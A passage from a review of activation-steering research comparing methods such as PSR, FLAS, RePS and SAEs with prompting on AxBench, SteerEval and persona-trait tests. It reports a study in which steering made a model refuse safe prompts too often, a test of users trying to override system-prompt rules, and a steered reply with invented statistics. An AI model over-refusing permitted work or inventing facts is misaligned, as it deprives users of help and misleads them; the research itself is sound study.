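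The size of the change varied greatly between tokens. With a prompt for sycophancy, for example, it was large at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could become more or less flattering, and tiny at many other tokens. An ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard everywhere. PSR (prompt steering replacement) therefore varies the strength:

h′ = h + α × s(h) × v, where s(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

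The method learns the direction v, along with w and b, which set the steering strength at each token based on that token's activation. One version trains these values to reproduce the activations that the prompt produces. Another trains them to make the prompted reply more likely. Heyman and Vandeputte also tried steering a single layer and steering every layer.

The table compares versions that they trained to reproduce the prompt's activations:

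| Layers steered | Strength | 2B score | 9B score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 only | Same for every token | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Layer 20 only | Varies by token | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Every layer | Same for every token | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Every layer | Varies by token | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Most of the gain comes from steering every layer. Varying the strength adds 0.088 and 0.067 when the method steers every layer, but makes no real difference when it steers only one layer of the larger model.

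### FLAS

FLAS (flow-based activation steering), which Jin and colleagues introduced in May 2026, also works from a description of the concept. It moves each activation in several small steps and recalculates the direction after each one:

h(next) = h + (T / N) × v(h, t, c)

Here c is the description, t is how far the process has gone, N is the number of steps and T is the total strength. A small network, about the size of one of the model's layers, calculates v from the description, the current activation and the activations of earlier tokens. If v were always the same direction, the steps would add up to ordinary steering with strength T. Because v can change, the path can bend and can differ between tokens. In practice, the total shifts at different tokens have an average cosine similarity of only 0.29.

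The researchers trained the network on about 16,000 AxBench concepts, using only replies that contain the concept. They varied T during training and added a penalty for moving activations in similar directions for different concepts.

On new concepts in the smaller model, FLAS scored 0.837 with one step, already above prompting's 0.762. It reached 0.970 with two steps and 1.015 with three, while ten steps added almost nothing more. The number of training concepts mattered more than the number of steps, because FLAS scored below prompting after training on about 1,900 concepts and above it after about 5,500. By comparison, a RePS vector is trained on 72 pairs for one concept. FLAS also makes text generation about 1.5 times slower on the smaller model and 1.4 times slower on the larger one.

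### The scores beside prompting

The next table also includes contrastive covariance steering (CCS), a method from *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) that requires no gradient descent. CCS starts with the average activation for one concept and subtracts the average across all the concepts. It then keeps only the directions along which the target concept's activations vary more than those of the others. This second step removes incidental differences in topic or style that a difference in means alone would carry into the output. When the researchers took about 90% of the examples from one group of topics, the score fell by 46% without the second step and by 12% with it.

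In the table, "familiar" concepts appeared in a method's training and "new" ones did not. All the methods except CCS use concepts from layer 20 and are judged by GPT-4o-mini with AxBench's rubrics.

| Method | 2B score | Prompting, 2B | 9B score | Prompting, 9B | Main differences from AxBench's original setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.731 | 0.630 | 1.075 | None |
| RePS, single vector | 0.606 | 0.731 | 0.892 | 1.075 | Adds an ordinary reply to each training example |
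| RePS, used to train LoReFT | 0.805 | 0.731 | 0.757 | 1.075 | Same, and steers four layers |
| HyperSteer, familiar concepts | 0.742 | 0.731 | 1.091 | 1.075 | Trains on many concepts together |
| HyperSteer, new concepts | 0.608 | 0.762 | 0.934 | 1.091 | Same, with different test concepts |
| PSR, every layer | 0.871 | 0.731 | 1.120 | 1.075 | Steers every layer |
| FLAS, familiar concepts | 1.025 | 0.731 | 1.185 | 1.075 | Own sample of 100 concepts, longer replies, one strength for all concepts |
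| FLAS, new concepts | 1.015 | 0.762 | 1.113 | 1.091 | Same |
| CCS | – | – | 0.84 | 1.03 | Qwen judge, 50 concepts, layer 21, longer replies, a simpler prompt |

Prompting is easier to beat on the smaller model, which often fails to include the concept when asked. RePS-trained LoReFT had already beaten prompting on that model by May 2025. On the larger model, the best result from adding the same vector to every token and every reply at one layer is 0.903, from the PSR experiments. Prompting therefore still beats this simple kind of steering, as AxBench originally found.

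Of the wins over prompting, PSR's is the most closely matched to AxBench, because Heyman and Vandeputte used the benchmark's own concepts, procedure and evaluation code. With PSR, the models expressed the concept more strongly than with prompting but answered the request somewhat less well. On the larger model, PSR's average concept score was 1.202, compared with 1.055 for prompting, but its instruction score was lower (1.743 against 1.858), as was its fluency score (1.096 against 1.132). On the smaller model, PSR had a higher concept score (1.064 against 0.719) and a lower instruction score (1.427 against 1.760). This trade-off raises the harmonic mean because prompting's lowest rating is its concept score.

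The FLAS scores are the highest but the hardest to compare. AxBench's creators did not publish their list of held-out concepts, so Jin and colleagues chose their own, and they copied the prompting scores from earlier papers. FLAS could write up to 256 tokens, twice AxBench's limit. The extra length probably helped, because the RePS researchers found that prompting scored higher with longer replies in almost every model they tried. However, FLAS used the same steering strength for every concept, which put it at a disadvantage.

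On new concepts in the larger model, FLAS leads prompting by only 0.022. Heyman and Vandeputte's rerun of AxBench's prompting baseline differed from the published score by about as much (1.054 instead of 1.075), so the two methods are effectively tied. On the smaller model, FLAS's lead of 0.253 is too large to be chance, though the longer replies may explain part of it.

A higher score also doesn't always mean that a user would prefer the reply. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the concept is numerical references and the user asks why stars are hard to see in cities. The prompted model gives a sensible explanation without numbers and scores zero. AxBench doesn't penalise invented facts, and FLAS scores 1.2 for a reply that includes "181,000 artificial lights" and other apparently invented statistics, including one attributed to a US government agency.

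All of these wins are on models with 9 billion parameters or fewer. The RePS researchers also tested larger Gemma 3 models on 100 concepts. Prompting scored 1.486 on the 12-billion-parameter model and 1.547 on the 27-billion-parameter model, while the best RePS vectors scored 1.230 and 1.269. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for Gemma 2, because replies could be up to 768 tokens long, the length at which prompting did best on average. Prompting and RePS can still be compared with each other, and prompting's lead is larger than on the 9-billion-parameter model. FLAS scored 0.960 on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but Jin and colleagues compare this with prompting on the smaller Gemma, which doesn't show whether FLAS would beat prompting on Qwen.

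### Did AxBench underrate sparse autoencoders?

Defenders of SAEs argue that SAEs score low on AxBench because of how the benchmark chose features. Its automatic descriptions of features can be wrong, and steering with a feature that responds to a concept may not make the model produce that concept.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov address the second problem with an *output score* that measures a feature's effect directly. They amplify the feature and check how much more likely the model becomes to write the words that the feature's direction favours. Discarding features with low output scores produced the near-tripling of SAE steering scores.

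This is useful to someone looking for a feature that works, but the new average covers only the features that were kept. Suppose a third of 500 features steer with an average score of 0.5 and the rest score zero. The overall average is about 0.17. Discarding the failures raises it to 0.5, although no feature steers better than before. A user who wants one of the discarded concepts still has no way to produce it.

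Jørgensen and Hansen also replaced the automatic descriptions with Stack Exchange tags. For each forum, their method works as follows:

1. Run the posts through the model and record how often each SAE feature is active in each post.
2. Treat each feature as a detector for each tag. A good match is active in most posts with the tag and in few posts without it.
3. Drop tags that appear on fewer than 50 posts and features with a very low output score.
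4. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

They did this for 11 forums, on topics from cooking to law, at layers 17 and 32 of the larger Gemma 2 model. They tested each feature at 20 strengths on 20 instructions, then chose the strength using one set of replies and scored it on another.

Features from several forums steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. Jørgensen and Hansen plot each forum's average without listing the values, but LoRA scored 0.602 and 0.580 on this model in AxBench, so features from the best forums scored roughly 0.6. The original SAE scores were 0.191 and 0.140. Prompting scored about 1.07 in AxBench and even higher on the Stack Exchange tags.

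When the researchers tested 100 random features with their original descriptions, the scores were largely consistent with AxBench's, so the choice of steering strengths is unlikely to explain the gain.

The comparison with LoRA is much weaker. LoRA's score comes from AxBench's 500 concepts, many of them vague, while the SAE scores come from simple tags that already had a well-matched feature. Prompting also scores higher on the tags, which suggests that they are easier. LoRA might improve on them too, but Jørgensen and Hansen didn't retrain it. A fair test would train LoRA and DiffMean on the same tags and include tags without a good feature.

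Comparing SAEs with prompting is fairer because both methods had to express the same tags. SAEs had much lower concept scores than prompting with the original descriptions, but the gap mostly closed with the tags. The remaining difference in the overall score must come mainly from SAE replies being less relevant or less fluent, or from the concept appearing in replies that fail in another way.

Better labels are only part of the explanation. The features the method selected also steered better than random ones when tested with their original descriptions, even without the output-score filter. Removing that filter made only a modest difference overall. Matching features to tags therefore also seems to find features that steer well. This is surprising, since the features that detected concepts best in AxBench steered no better than the others. One possible reason is that common forum topics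 are easier to steer towards than typical AxBench concepts.

The judge may also have been too strict with some SAE replies. In one example, the label was "cavalry" and the user asked for a clearer version of "The chicken is ready to eat". The steered reply introduced a hungry horse, but the judge gave it zero for the concept. In another, the label was "spain" and the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, which also got zero. In a small trial, students tended to be more generous than the judge on some ratings, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear evidence that the judge favoured particular methods.

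The results held up at layer 17, which the researchers hadn't used to tune the method. But they couldn't steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model well using a different set of SAEs. So AxBench's low score is a reasonable estimate for a random feature with an automatic description, but it underestimates what carefully chosen features can do on Gemma 2. Neither set of results shows that SAEs can match supervised methods on concepts chosen in advance.

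### Is prompting a fair baseline?

Prompting is arguably an unfair baseline because developers have trained the model to follow instructions and the prompt names the concept that the judge looks for.

The second advantage is smaller than it seems, because most of the steering methods use the same information. HyperSteer and FLAS take the concept's description as input. RePS and ReFT-r1 are trained on replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote when told to include the concept, and PSR is also trained on the activations that a steering prompt produces. The objection applies best to SAEs, which are trained without information about which concepts the benchmark will test.

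AxBench may also disadvantage trained methods, because its training instructions match the concept's genre but its test instructions don't. This mismatch can't affect prompting, which needs no training examples. The RePS researchers found large differences in steering scores between text, code and mathematics concepts, and suspected the mismatch was the cause. For their Gemma 3 tests, they therefore took all the training instructions from the general text set, and prompting still scored highest.

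In practice, users who prompt a model can benefit from its instruction training, and Jørgensen and Hansen largely accept this argument for prompting. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is less useful in products than in research, where researchers can use it to test whether a feature causes the behaviour its label describes. For that purpose, the relevant comparison is with other features or vectors, and we learn little from a feature losing to a prompt. As Jin and colleagues point out, prompting also requires a stronger model to write a prompt for each concept, which AxBench's scores don't take into account.

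The practical argument for prompting also depends on the task. Xenos and colleagues found that CCS lost to prompting on AxBench but beat it on other targets. On the larger Gemma 2 model, CCS scored 82.4 out of 100 for personality traits and 89.4 for emotions, while prompting scored 70.4 and 76.7. These results may overstate CCS's advantage, because the researchers reported CCS at its best strength and used short, simple prompts. On a test of truthful answers, their prompt even lowered the score from 79.5 to 71.9, so a better one might have narrowed the gaps.

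A user can also try to override a prompt. Wu and colleagues tested this in the RePS study with 20 rules, such as using hashtags or writing only in capitals. They tried to keep the model from following each rule while the user tried to make it do so. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, steering with a RePS vector scored 0.870 out of 2, compared with 0.427 for a system prompt placed before the request and 0.171 for one placed after it. Without such attacks, prompting kept AxBench concepts out of the same model's replies better than steering did, scoring 1.297 against 1.035.

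Prompts may also become less effective over a long conversation. Xenos and colleagues tested five AxBench concepts over 20 turns with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. At the first turn, 91% of replies with a system prompt were fluent and expressed the concept, compared with 93% of replies with CCS. By the last turn, the rate had fallen to 71% with the system prompt and 80% with CCS.

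## Does steering work on precise targets as well as broad ones?

A simple steering vector can make a model sound enthusiastic, but it almost never makes the model use a particular word such as "hooray". SteerEval, which Xu and colleagues released in March 2026, shows this drop in effectiveness most clearly. Steering works better on narrow subjects, such as a fear of marriage, at least when the prompt lets the model bring them up.

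### Two meanings of "fine-grained"

Papers use "fine-grained" for two kinds of concept. Some have a narrow subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge rather than architecture, though a reply can bring in the bridge in many ways. Others set a strict requirement on form, such as including the word "hooray", writing only in lower case or putting the whole reply in quotation marks. A short program can check most of these requirements.

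A concept can be precise in its subject without being precise in the form it requires, or the reverse. Most of AxBench's concepts are fairly narrow subjects with no fixed form, while writing in lower case is a strict requirement that can apply to any subject. The difference matters for steering because a subject usually affects words throughout a reply, whereas a strict requirement may affect only a single word or punctuation mark.

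### How SteerEval is built

SteerEval covers personality, sentiment and language features, and divides each into three levels. Level 1 specifies what to express, level 2 how to express it, and level 3 an exact feature that the reply must contain:

| Domain | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | Autonomy | Self-directed choice | Use "self-authored" |
| Sentiment | High enthusiasm | Celebratory emphasis | Use "hooray" |
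| Language features | More redundancy | Immediate paraphrase | Use "(i.e.," |

Suppose a user asks how a team project went. At level 1, any excited reply would do. At level 2, the reply should celebrate the team's work rather than just praise it. At level 3, the reply must include "hooray".

Each level of each domain has 8 concepts, which makes 72 in all. Each concept has 70 training samples, 5 for choosing the steering strength and 30 for testing, for a total of 7,560. A language model writes the data in four steps:

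1. **Concepts.** The model describes the domain and then writes concepts at all three levels. Its instructions for level 3 ask for rare features that a program could check. These can be words, but also punctuation patterns or word counts.
2. **Questions.** The model writes everyday questions to which the concept is relevant.
3. **Rewriting.** The model rewrites each question so that it invites a related but different concept. If the target is pride, "How did you achieve such great success?" might become "Who were the mentors or teammates that supported you during this project?" An unsteered model would probably answer the new question with gratitude.
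4. **Answers.** The model writes one answer that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite, changing as few words as possible. In the pride example, one answer says "I drove the vision" and the other says "they drove the vision".

Human annotators then reviewed the data. They checked a random fifth of the samples and accepted 94.1% of them.

The rewriting makes the test harder because the steered model has to express pride when answering a question that invites thanks. But the question is still about success at work, so pride, unlike many AxBench concepts, can fit naturally into the answer.

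An LLM judge rates each reply from 0 to 4 for concept, instruction and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. The concept rubric gives 2 for a passing mention, 3 for a clear expression that isn't the main focus, and 4 if the concept dominates the reply. This scale suits a broad concept like enthusiasm better than a specific word like "hooray". A good reply that uses the word once fully meets the requirement, but the judge could reasonably call it a passing mention. A 2 for concept and 4s for instruction and fluency give an overall score of 3, so a level 3 score of about 3 may be close to the maximum for natural writing.

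### Results at the three levels

Xu and colleagues compared prompting with three ways of making a steering vector. They steered one layer per model and chose a strength for each concept. The prompting baseline came in two versions, one without examples and one with three example pairs. The table gives the overall score averaged over the three domains:

| Method | Gemma 2 9B, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Qwen 2.5 7B, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Llama 3.1 8B, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
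|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 2.75 | 2.84 | 3.11 | 2.85 | 3.12 | 2.72 |
| Prompting with examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 | 3.08 | 3.36 | 3.27 | 3.33 | 3.50 | 3.21 |
| PCA | 1.78 | 1.49 | 0.07 | 1.68 | 1.37 | 0.06 | 1.57 | 1.62 | 0.13 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 2.69 | 2.70 | 0.14 | 2.68 | 2.83 | 0.16 |
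| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.79 | 2.74 | 1.01 | 2.87 | 2.78 | 1.00 |

These averages come from the paper's main results table because some of the averages in its text differ. For example, the text gives DiffMean averages of 2.76 at level 1 and 0.07 at level 3 on Gemma, which fit only if they also include reasoning patterns, a fourth domain from the appendix.

At level 1, DiffMean and RePS do about as well as prompting without examples. In AxBench, DiffMean was far behind prompting, scoring 0.322 out of 2 at the same layer of the same Gemma model, compared with 1.075 for prompting. This benchmark derives its vectors from closely matched answers and uses concepts that suit the questions, so both its training data and its test are easier for steering than AxBench's.

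The paper describes control as getting worse at finer levels, but the decline is uneven. DiffMean scores about the same at levels 1 and 2 (slightly higher at level 2 on Llama), then falls almost to zero at level 3. RePS, which learns its vector by training on pairs of answers, loses about a third of its score on Gemma between levels 1 and 3, and nearly two thirds on the other two models.

An unsteered model often sounds somewhat enthusiastic but hardly ever writes "hooray", so part of each level 1 score would be there without steering or prompting. On Gemma, RePS adds about 1.8 points to the unsteered score at both level 1 and level 3. Prompting adds 1.8 points at level 1 and 3.1 at level 3, where the target is an exact word. This larger gain offsets the lower unsteered score, so prompting's total stays at around 3.

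The next table gives averages over the three models, using prompting without examples:

| Domain | Prompting, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | DiffMean, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | RePS, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 2.74 | 3.02 | 3.28 | 2.82 | 3.05 | 0.07 | 2.90 | 3.31 | 1.23 |
| Sentiment | 3.15 | 3.17 | 2.79 | 2.69 | 2.56 | 0.03 | 2.92 | 2.57 | 1.18 |
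| Language features | 2.67 | 2.98 | 2.89 | 2.86 | 2.77 | 0.29 | 2.86 | 2.36 | 1.53 |
| Reasoning patterns | 3.26 | 3.42 | 3.19 | 1.82 | 1.54 | 0.14 | 2.24 | 1.76 | 0.60 |

Xu and colleagues report that RePS did best on personality, then sentiment, then language features, and they take this as support for their view that these domains lie at different depths in the model. But in their results table, language features (2.25) score very slightly higher than sentiment (2.22), and personality (2.48) leads only because of its level 2 results. With only eight concepts per level, one or two easy ones could produce that lead.

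Broad targets aren't always easy to steer. In the reasoning domain, level 1 concepts include drawing conclusions strictly from stated premises, and DiffMean scores 1.82 on them, far below prompting's 3.26. A model can sound enthusiastic by choosing different words, while reasoning from premises also affects which claims it makes and their order.

The chosen strengths help explain DiffMean's scores at level 3. On Gemma, the search chose strengths between 3 and 8 for every level 1 concept, but chose 1, the lowest value listed, for 18 of the 24 level 3 concepts. This is probably because no strength produced the required feature in the five validation replies, so all strengths tied at or near zero. The final replies for those 18 concepts were therefore hardly steered, which left them as fluent and relevant as the unsteered model's replies and just as unlikely to contain the required feature.

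Stronger steering doesn't seem to solve the problem. In the examples Xu and colleagues examined, the concept score at level 3 often stayed low even when steering was strong enough to damage the reply. RePS did produce the required features, but it made replies less fluent. On Gemma, its fluency ratings at level 3 were between 2.89 and 3.13, compared with about 3.7 without steering.

### Why exact words are hard

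Xu and colleagues base their explanation on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical machinery that carries it out. They match these to their three levels and suggest that finer levels need deeper processing. But Marr's levels are different ways of describing one system, not stages of a computation, so they give no reason to expect "hooray" to be harder to steer towards than enthusiasm. If depth inside the model were the obstacle, the best layer for steering should change with the level, but the experiments used the same layer for all three.

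A simpler explanation is that averaging dilutes a small difference. SteerEval largely follows the settings of AxBench, where DiffMean averages activations over the tokens of each answer. Two answers that differ in enthusiasm may differ in many places, while two that differ only in "hooray" are nearly identical. If the word takes up 2 of an answer's 80 tokens and the other activations barely change, the average difference is about a fortieth of the difference at the word.

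A small difference between the two sets of answers produces a short vector, which a higher strength can make up for. But raising the strength also amplifies any incidental differences between the sets. If these are as large as the diluted signal, the vector will point partly in the wrong direction, and changing the strength can't correct that.

The position of the difference may matter even more than its size. A model chooses each token using the activations at the previous one. If two answers are identical up to "hooray", their activations before that word are identical too, and the subtraction cancels them. The vector then captures the model's state just after writing the word and contains nothing about its state just before. This should be less of a problem for enthusiasm, because enthusiastic text is likely to be followed by more of it, while one "hooray" does little to make another likely.

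The RePS scores support the idea that DiffMean's problem is how it makes the vector. RePS uses the same answers and also adds one vector at one layer, but it is trained directly to make the right answer more probable. Its score of 1.92 on Gemma shows that this layer contains useful directions for many exact requirements. But RePS still does worse at level 3 than at level 1, so DiffMean's averaging can't be the whole explanation.

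No experiment in SteerEval separates these explanations. A direct test would build DiffMean vectors for the same words from the token just before each word and compare them with vectors averaged over whole answers. Repeating this at several layers would test the role of depth. Level 3 features are rare by design, so the benchmark can't show whether a strict but common requirement, such as using a bulleted list, would be easier to steer toward.

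### Other tests of strict requirements

In an older paper, *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) ran the same requests with and without an instruction, such as giving the output in JSON, a structured data format. Instead of averaging over answers, they recorded the activations at the last token of the request, before the model had written anything, and averaged the differences to get the steering vector. They also adjusted the strength at each token so that the activation moved only as far along the vector as it typically did with the instruction present.

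When the prompt contained no instruction, steering raised the share of replies in the right format from about 10% to about 30%. The 10% were accidental successes, such as a reply that happened to contain no commas. With a written instruction and no steering, accuracy was between 60% and 90%.

Heyman and Vandeputte reran this method on 12 kinds of format instruction and 14 instructions to answer in a particular language. They compared it with vectors trained to make the correct replies more probable, including a version of PSR, their method for varying the steering strength from token to token. The table shows the percentage of replies that passed the test's checking script. Each steering method in the table changes a single layer, and only the last row has the instruction in the prompt.

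| Method | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Difference in means at the last prompt token | 29.0 | 39.1 | 19.8 | 30.8 |
| Trained vector, same strength at every token | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Trained vector, strength varies by token (PSR) | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Prompting | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

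The trained vector, applied at a constant strength, barely helped on three of the four models. This method doesn't average activations, so dilution can't be the reason. When the strength could vary, a single direction at a single layer met more than half of the requirements. This kind of steering can therefore produce a strict format, and choosing when to steer seems to matter a great deal.

Two details limit what we can conclude from this about "hooray". The researchers fixed the overall strength at 1 for the trained vectors, so a constant vector might have done better with tuning. And many of these requirements, such as answering in German or in lower case, affect the whole reply, not just one word. Steering also helped when added to a prompt. On Phi-3 Mini, PSR with the written instruction reached 89.8%, compared with 72.5% for the instruction alone, while coherence fell by about two points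 out of 100.

Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) steered a model towards single words in *AutoLexSteer*. They had the model guess a word from clues. For "bank", one prompt listed "money, finance, teller, account", and the contrasting prompt for "treasury" listed "money, finance, bonds, reserve". They took the activations at the last token of each prompt, when the model was about to guess, and averaged the differences over roughly 130 pairs.

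They then tested 15 nouns by having Llama 3.1 8B complete sentences. Without steering, the model continued "The government moved public reserves to the" with "treasury", but with steering it wrote "bank". An LLM judge rated the shift towards the target from 0 to 2. The average was 0.66 when the sentence suggested the rival word, and 0.79 when the vector combined five rival words. A simpler vector made from the model's input representations of the two words scored 0.21.

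So a difference in means can produce a chosen word at least some of the time, if it is taken from activations just before the model writes the word. This is only indirect evidence for the explanations based on averaging and position. The sentences already needed a noun from the same family, so the model only had to swap nouns. In sentences about unrelated things, the average score was 0.18. Wang and colleagues count this as a success, because a good vector for "bank" shouldn't disturb a sentence about a vaccine appointment. SteerEval requires almost the opposite, since "hooray" has to appear in replies where the model would not otherwise have used any such word.

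Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, tested the same methods on broad traits, narrow subjects and strict rules. UniSteer is a network that reads a written description of the target and moves the activations accordingly. The strict rules come from RECAST, whose prompts each contain five or ten constraints, such as ending with a certain phrase. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Method | Personality traits (out of 100) | AxBench concepts (out of 2) | Five constraints (% satisfied) | Ten constraints (% satisfied) |
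|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.10 | 0.00 | 21.49 | 10.44 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 80.67 | 0.11 | 20.68 | 10.04 |
| LoReFT | 42.78 | 0.60 | 20.06 | 8.84 |
| UniSteer | 81.75 | 0.68 | 21.49 | 13.05 |

Contrastive activation addition, a form of DiffMean, changed personality a lot but helped little with AxBench concepts and not at all with the strict rules. LoReFT, which is trained instead of averaging activations, also failed on the rules. UniSteer improved on the rules only when there were ten constraints, and the gain was 2.6 points.

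The columns also differ in ways other than precision. The personality score leaves out replies with a coherence of 40 or less, so a method isn't penalised for producing them. For the rules, each vector represented a type of constraint, such as "end with", rather than the particular phrase. The model also had to satisfy several constraints at once, and their vectors may have interfered with each other. The results are consistent with SteerEval's finding that success with traits doesn't carry over to exact requirements, but they don't establish the reason.

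### Testing personality traits

The personality scores in that table come from the persona-vector test, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. It covers broad traits such as sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make things up. As Heyman and Vandeputte describe it, a language model writes 40 questions for each trait, half for training and half for testing. It also writes five instructions that encourage the trait and five that encourage the opposite. The target model answers the training questions under these instructions, and the experimenter makes a vector from the two sets of answers. The steered model then answers each of the 20 test questions ten times without any instruction.

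An LLM judge scores trait expression and coherence separately, without combining them into a harmonic mean. The questions also make it easier for the model to show the trait than SteerEval's do. For example, one sycophancy question begins "Don't you think that modern fashion trends", which invites agreement.

With separate scores, a method can look good simply because the experimenter accepted less coherent text. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore adjusted each method's strength until its coherence reached a fixed level, and then compared trait expression. They did this at a coherence of 80 and again at the average coherence of the prompted replies. Each cell below gives both results, in that order:

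| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean, one layer | 46.1 / 28.9 | 49.8 / 30.2 | 74.8 / 34.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 91.1 / 66.8 | 98.8 / 74.7 | 83.3 / 60.9 |
| PSR, every layer | 98.6 / 92.5 | 99.2 / 96.4 | 96.8 / 83.9 |
| Prompting | – / 91.5 | – / 95.7 | – / 71.6 |

On Qwen, DiffMean scores less than half as much as prompting when the two methods' replies are equally coherent. DiffMean can reach 74.8, slightly above prompting's 71.6, but its replies are then less coherent. A simple vector can therefore produce a strong personality trait, though it damages the text more than a prompt does. Steering every layer with PSR removes this disadvantage. These scores are averages over only three traits, so small differences between methods may not hold for other traits.

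### Steering towards 512 narrow subjects

Another test has far more concepts, about 100 in each of five classes: fears, love of a particular place, personas, expertise in an academic field, and moods. Most of these concepts are narrow in subject but loose in form. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) used the test in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* to study how to make steering vectors.

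The researchers start with 400 general statements, such as "Money can't buy happiness", and prompts that ask the model for its thoughts on them. Half of the prompts begin with an extra sentence, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." The researchers derive the steering vector from the difference between the model's activations with and without this sentence. They mostly use a supervised method called a recursive feature machine to find the vector, but see a similar pattern with difference in means and three other methods.

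The result depended heavily on which token supplied the activations. Every prompt to Llama 3.1 8B ends with the same four tokens, which introduce the model's turn: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break. The table shows the percentage of concepts that the model successfully expressed under steering. For the last row, the researchers chose a token at each layer based on its attention to the extra sentence, meaning how strongly it drew on that sentence's activations.

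| Token used | Fears | Places | Personas | Expertise | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Closing marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

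When activations are read at the closing marker, as they were throughout an earlier study, steering works on nearly all the moods, which are broad concepts, but on only a tenth of the fears, which are specific. Reading them two tokens earlier raises the success rate for fears to 74.5%, and with two further changes to the method, about 95% of all the concepts are steerable. Much of the apparent difficulty of steering narrow concepts therefore came from reading the activations in the wrong place.

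These percentages aren't comparable with AxBench scores. This test counts each concept as a success or a failure, whereas AxBench also lowers the score for partial damage to the reply. The success rate will also be too high if a concept counts as steerable whenever any of several strengths works. It is also easier to fit a fear of marriage into an answer to a general question about happiness than into an explanation of a piece of code.

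### Concepts whose direction changes with the question

Robertson and colleagues use "granularity" for something else again: how much a concept's direction changes from one question to another. They had a language model write five pairs of contrasting prompts for each concept and applied each pair to 100 questions, which gave 500 activation differences per layer. They then compared the directions of these differences, using cosine similarity:

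granularity = (average similarity between differences from the same question) / (average similarity between all differences)

If the average similarity is 0.6 between differences from the same question and 0.5 across all differences, the granularity is 1.2, and one direction suits most questions fairly well. If the overall average is 0.2 instead, the granularity is 3. Different prompts still produce similar directions for the same question, but the direction changes from question to question, so a single vector can only approximate them.

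Across 20 concepts and three models, concepts with higher granularity tended to have lower best scores (a correlation of −0.46) and to need longer searches for a good layer and strength (0.44). Granularity accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the best scores, so an experimenter couldn't use it alone to decide whether a concept is worth steering.

This measure doesn't correspond to SteerEval's levels. The concepts are mostly styles and themes, such as apathy or describing everything in terms of cooking, and a broad concept could have high granularity if the model represents it differently in different contexts. The results therefore can't explain why DiffMean fails on exact words. Robertson and colleagues mention a study by Bas and Novak in which abstract behaviours were often easier to steer than very specific ones, which is closer to SteerEval's results.

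The measure is more useful for deciding what to fix. When different prompts produce different directions for the same question, an experimenter can group similar prompts before averaging, or rescale the differences so that a few large ones don't dominate. In these experiments, these changes helped mainly with low-granularity concepts. Steering on high-granularity concepts stayed near the same limit however the researchers built the vector, and the researchers suggest methods that adapt the direction to each input instead.

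## How is the steering of safety behaviour evaluated?

Researchers who steer a model away from bias, hallucination or toxic language usually check its answers against known correct ones, because a fluent and relevant reply can still be false or biased. They also need to check other behaviours, because in SteeringSafety, a 2026 benchmark, steering one safety behaviour usually changed others, more often for the worse. Another study found that activation steering is better than prompting at removing toxic language but worse at adding topics.

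### Why safety needs other measures

AxBench's instruction and fluency rubrics don't measure whether a reply is true, so a test for hallucination needs questions with known answers or questions known to be unanswerable. For example, if a user gives a model a passage about a bridge and asks when the bridge opened, but the passage doesn't include the date, the model should say that the date is missing. A reply that invents a year could still get full marks on both rubrics. Testing for bias also requires its own questions, such as those in BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice test that checks whether a model's answers follow stereotypes about social groups.

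The goal is also often concept removal, not concept injection. In the RePS study, Wu and colleagues adapted AxBench to removal by reversing the concept rating:

removal rating = 2 − concept rating

In a removal test, a reply without the concept gets the top score of 2. An unsteered model would get this score on an ordinary request, so the test needs prompts that elicit the behaviour. Wu and colleagues had a language model rewrite AxBench's requests to elicit the concept.

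Steering can also make a model refuse too often. A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, but it is useless. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that steering Phi-3 Mini towards refusal made it reject more safe prompts and lowered its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model didn't refuse any questions on those tests, so its scores must have fallen because steering made its answers worse.

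### An early study of social bias

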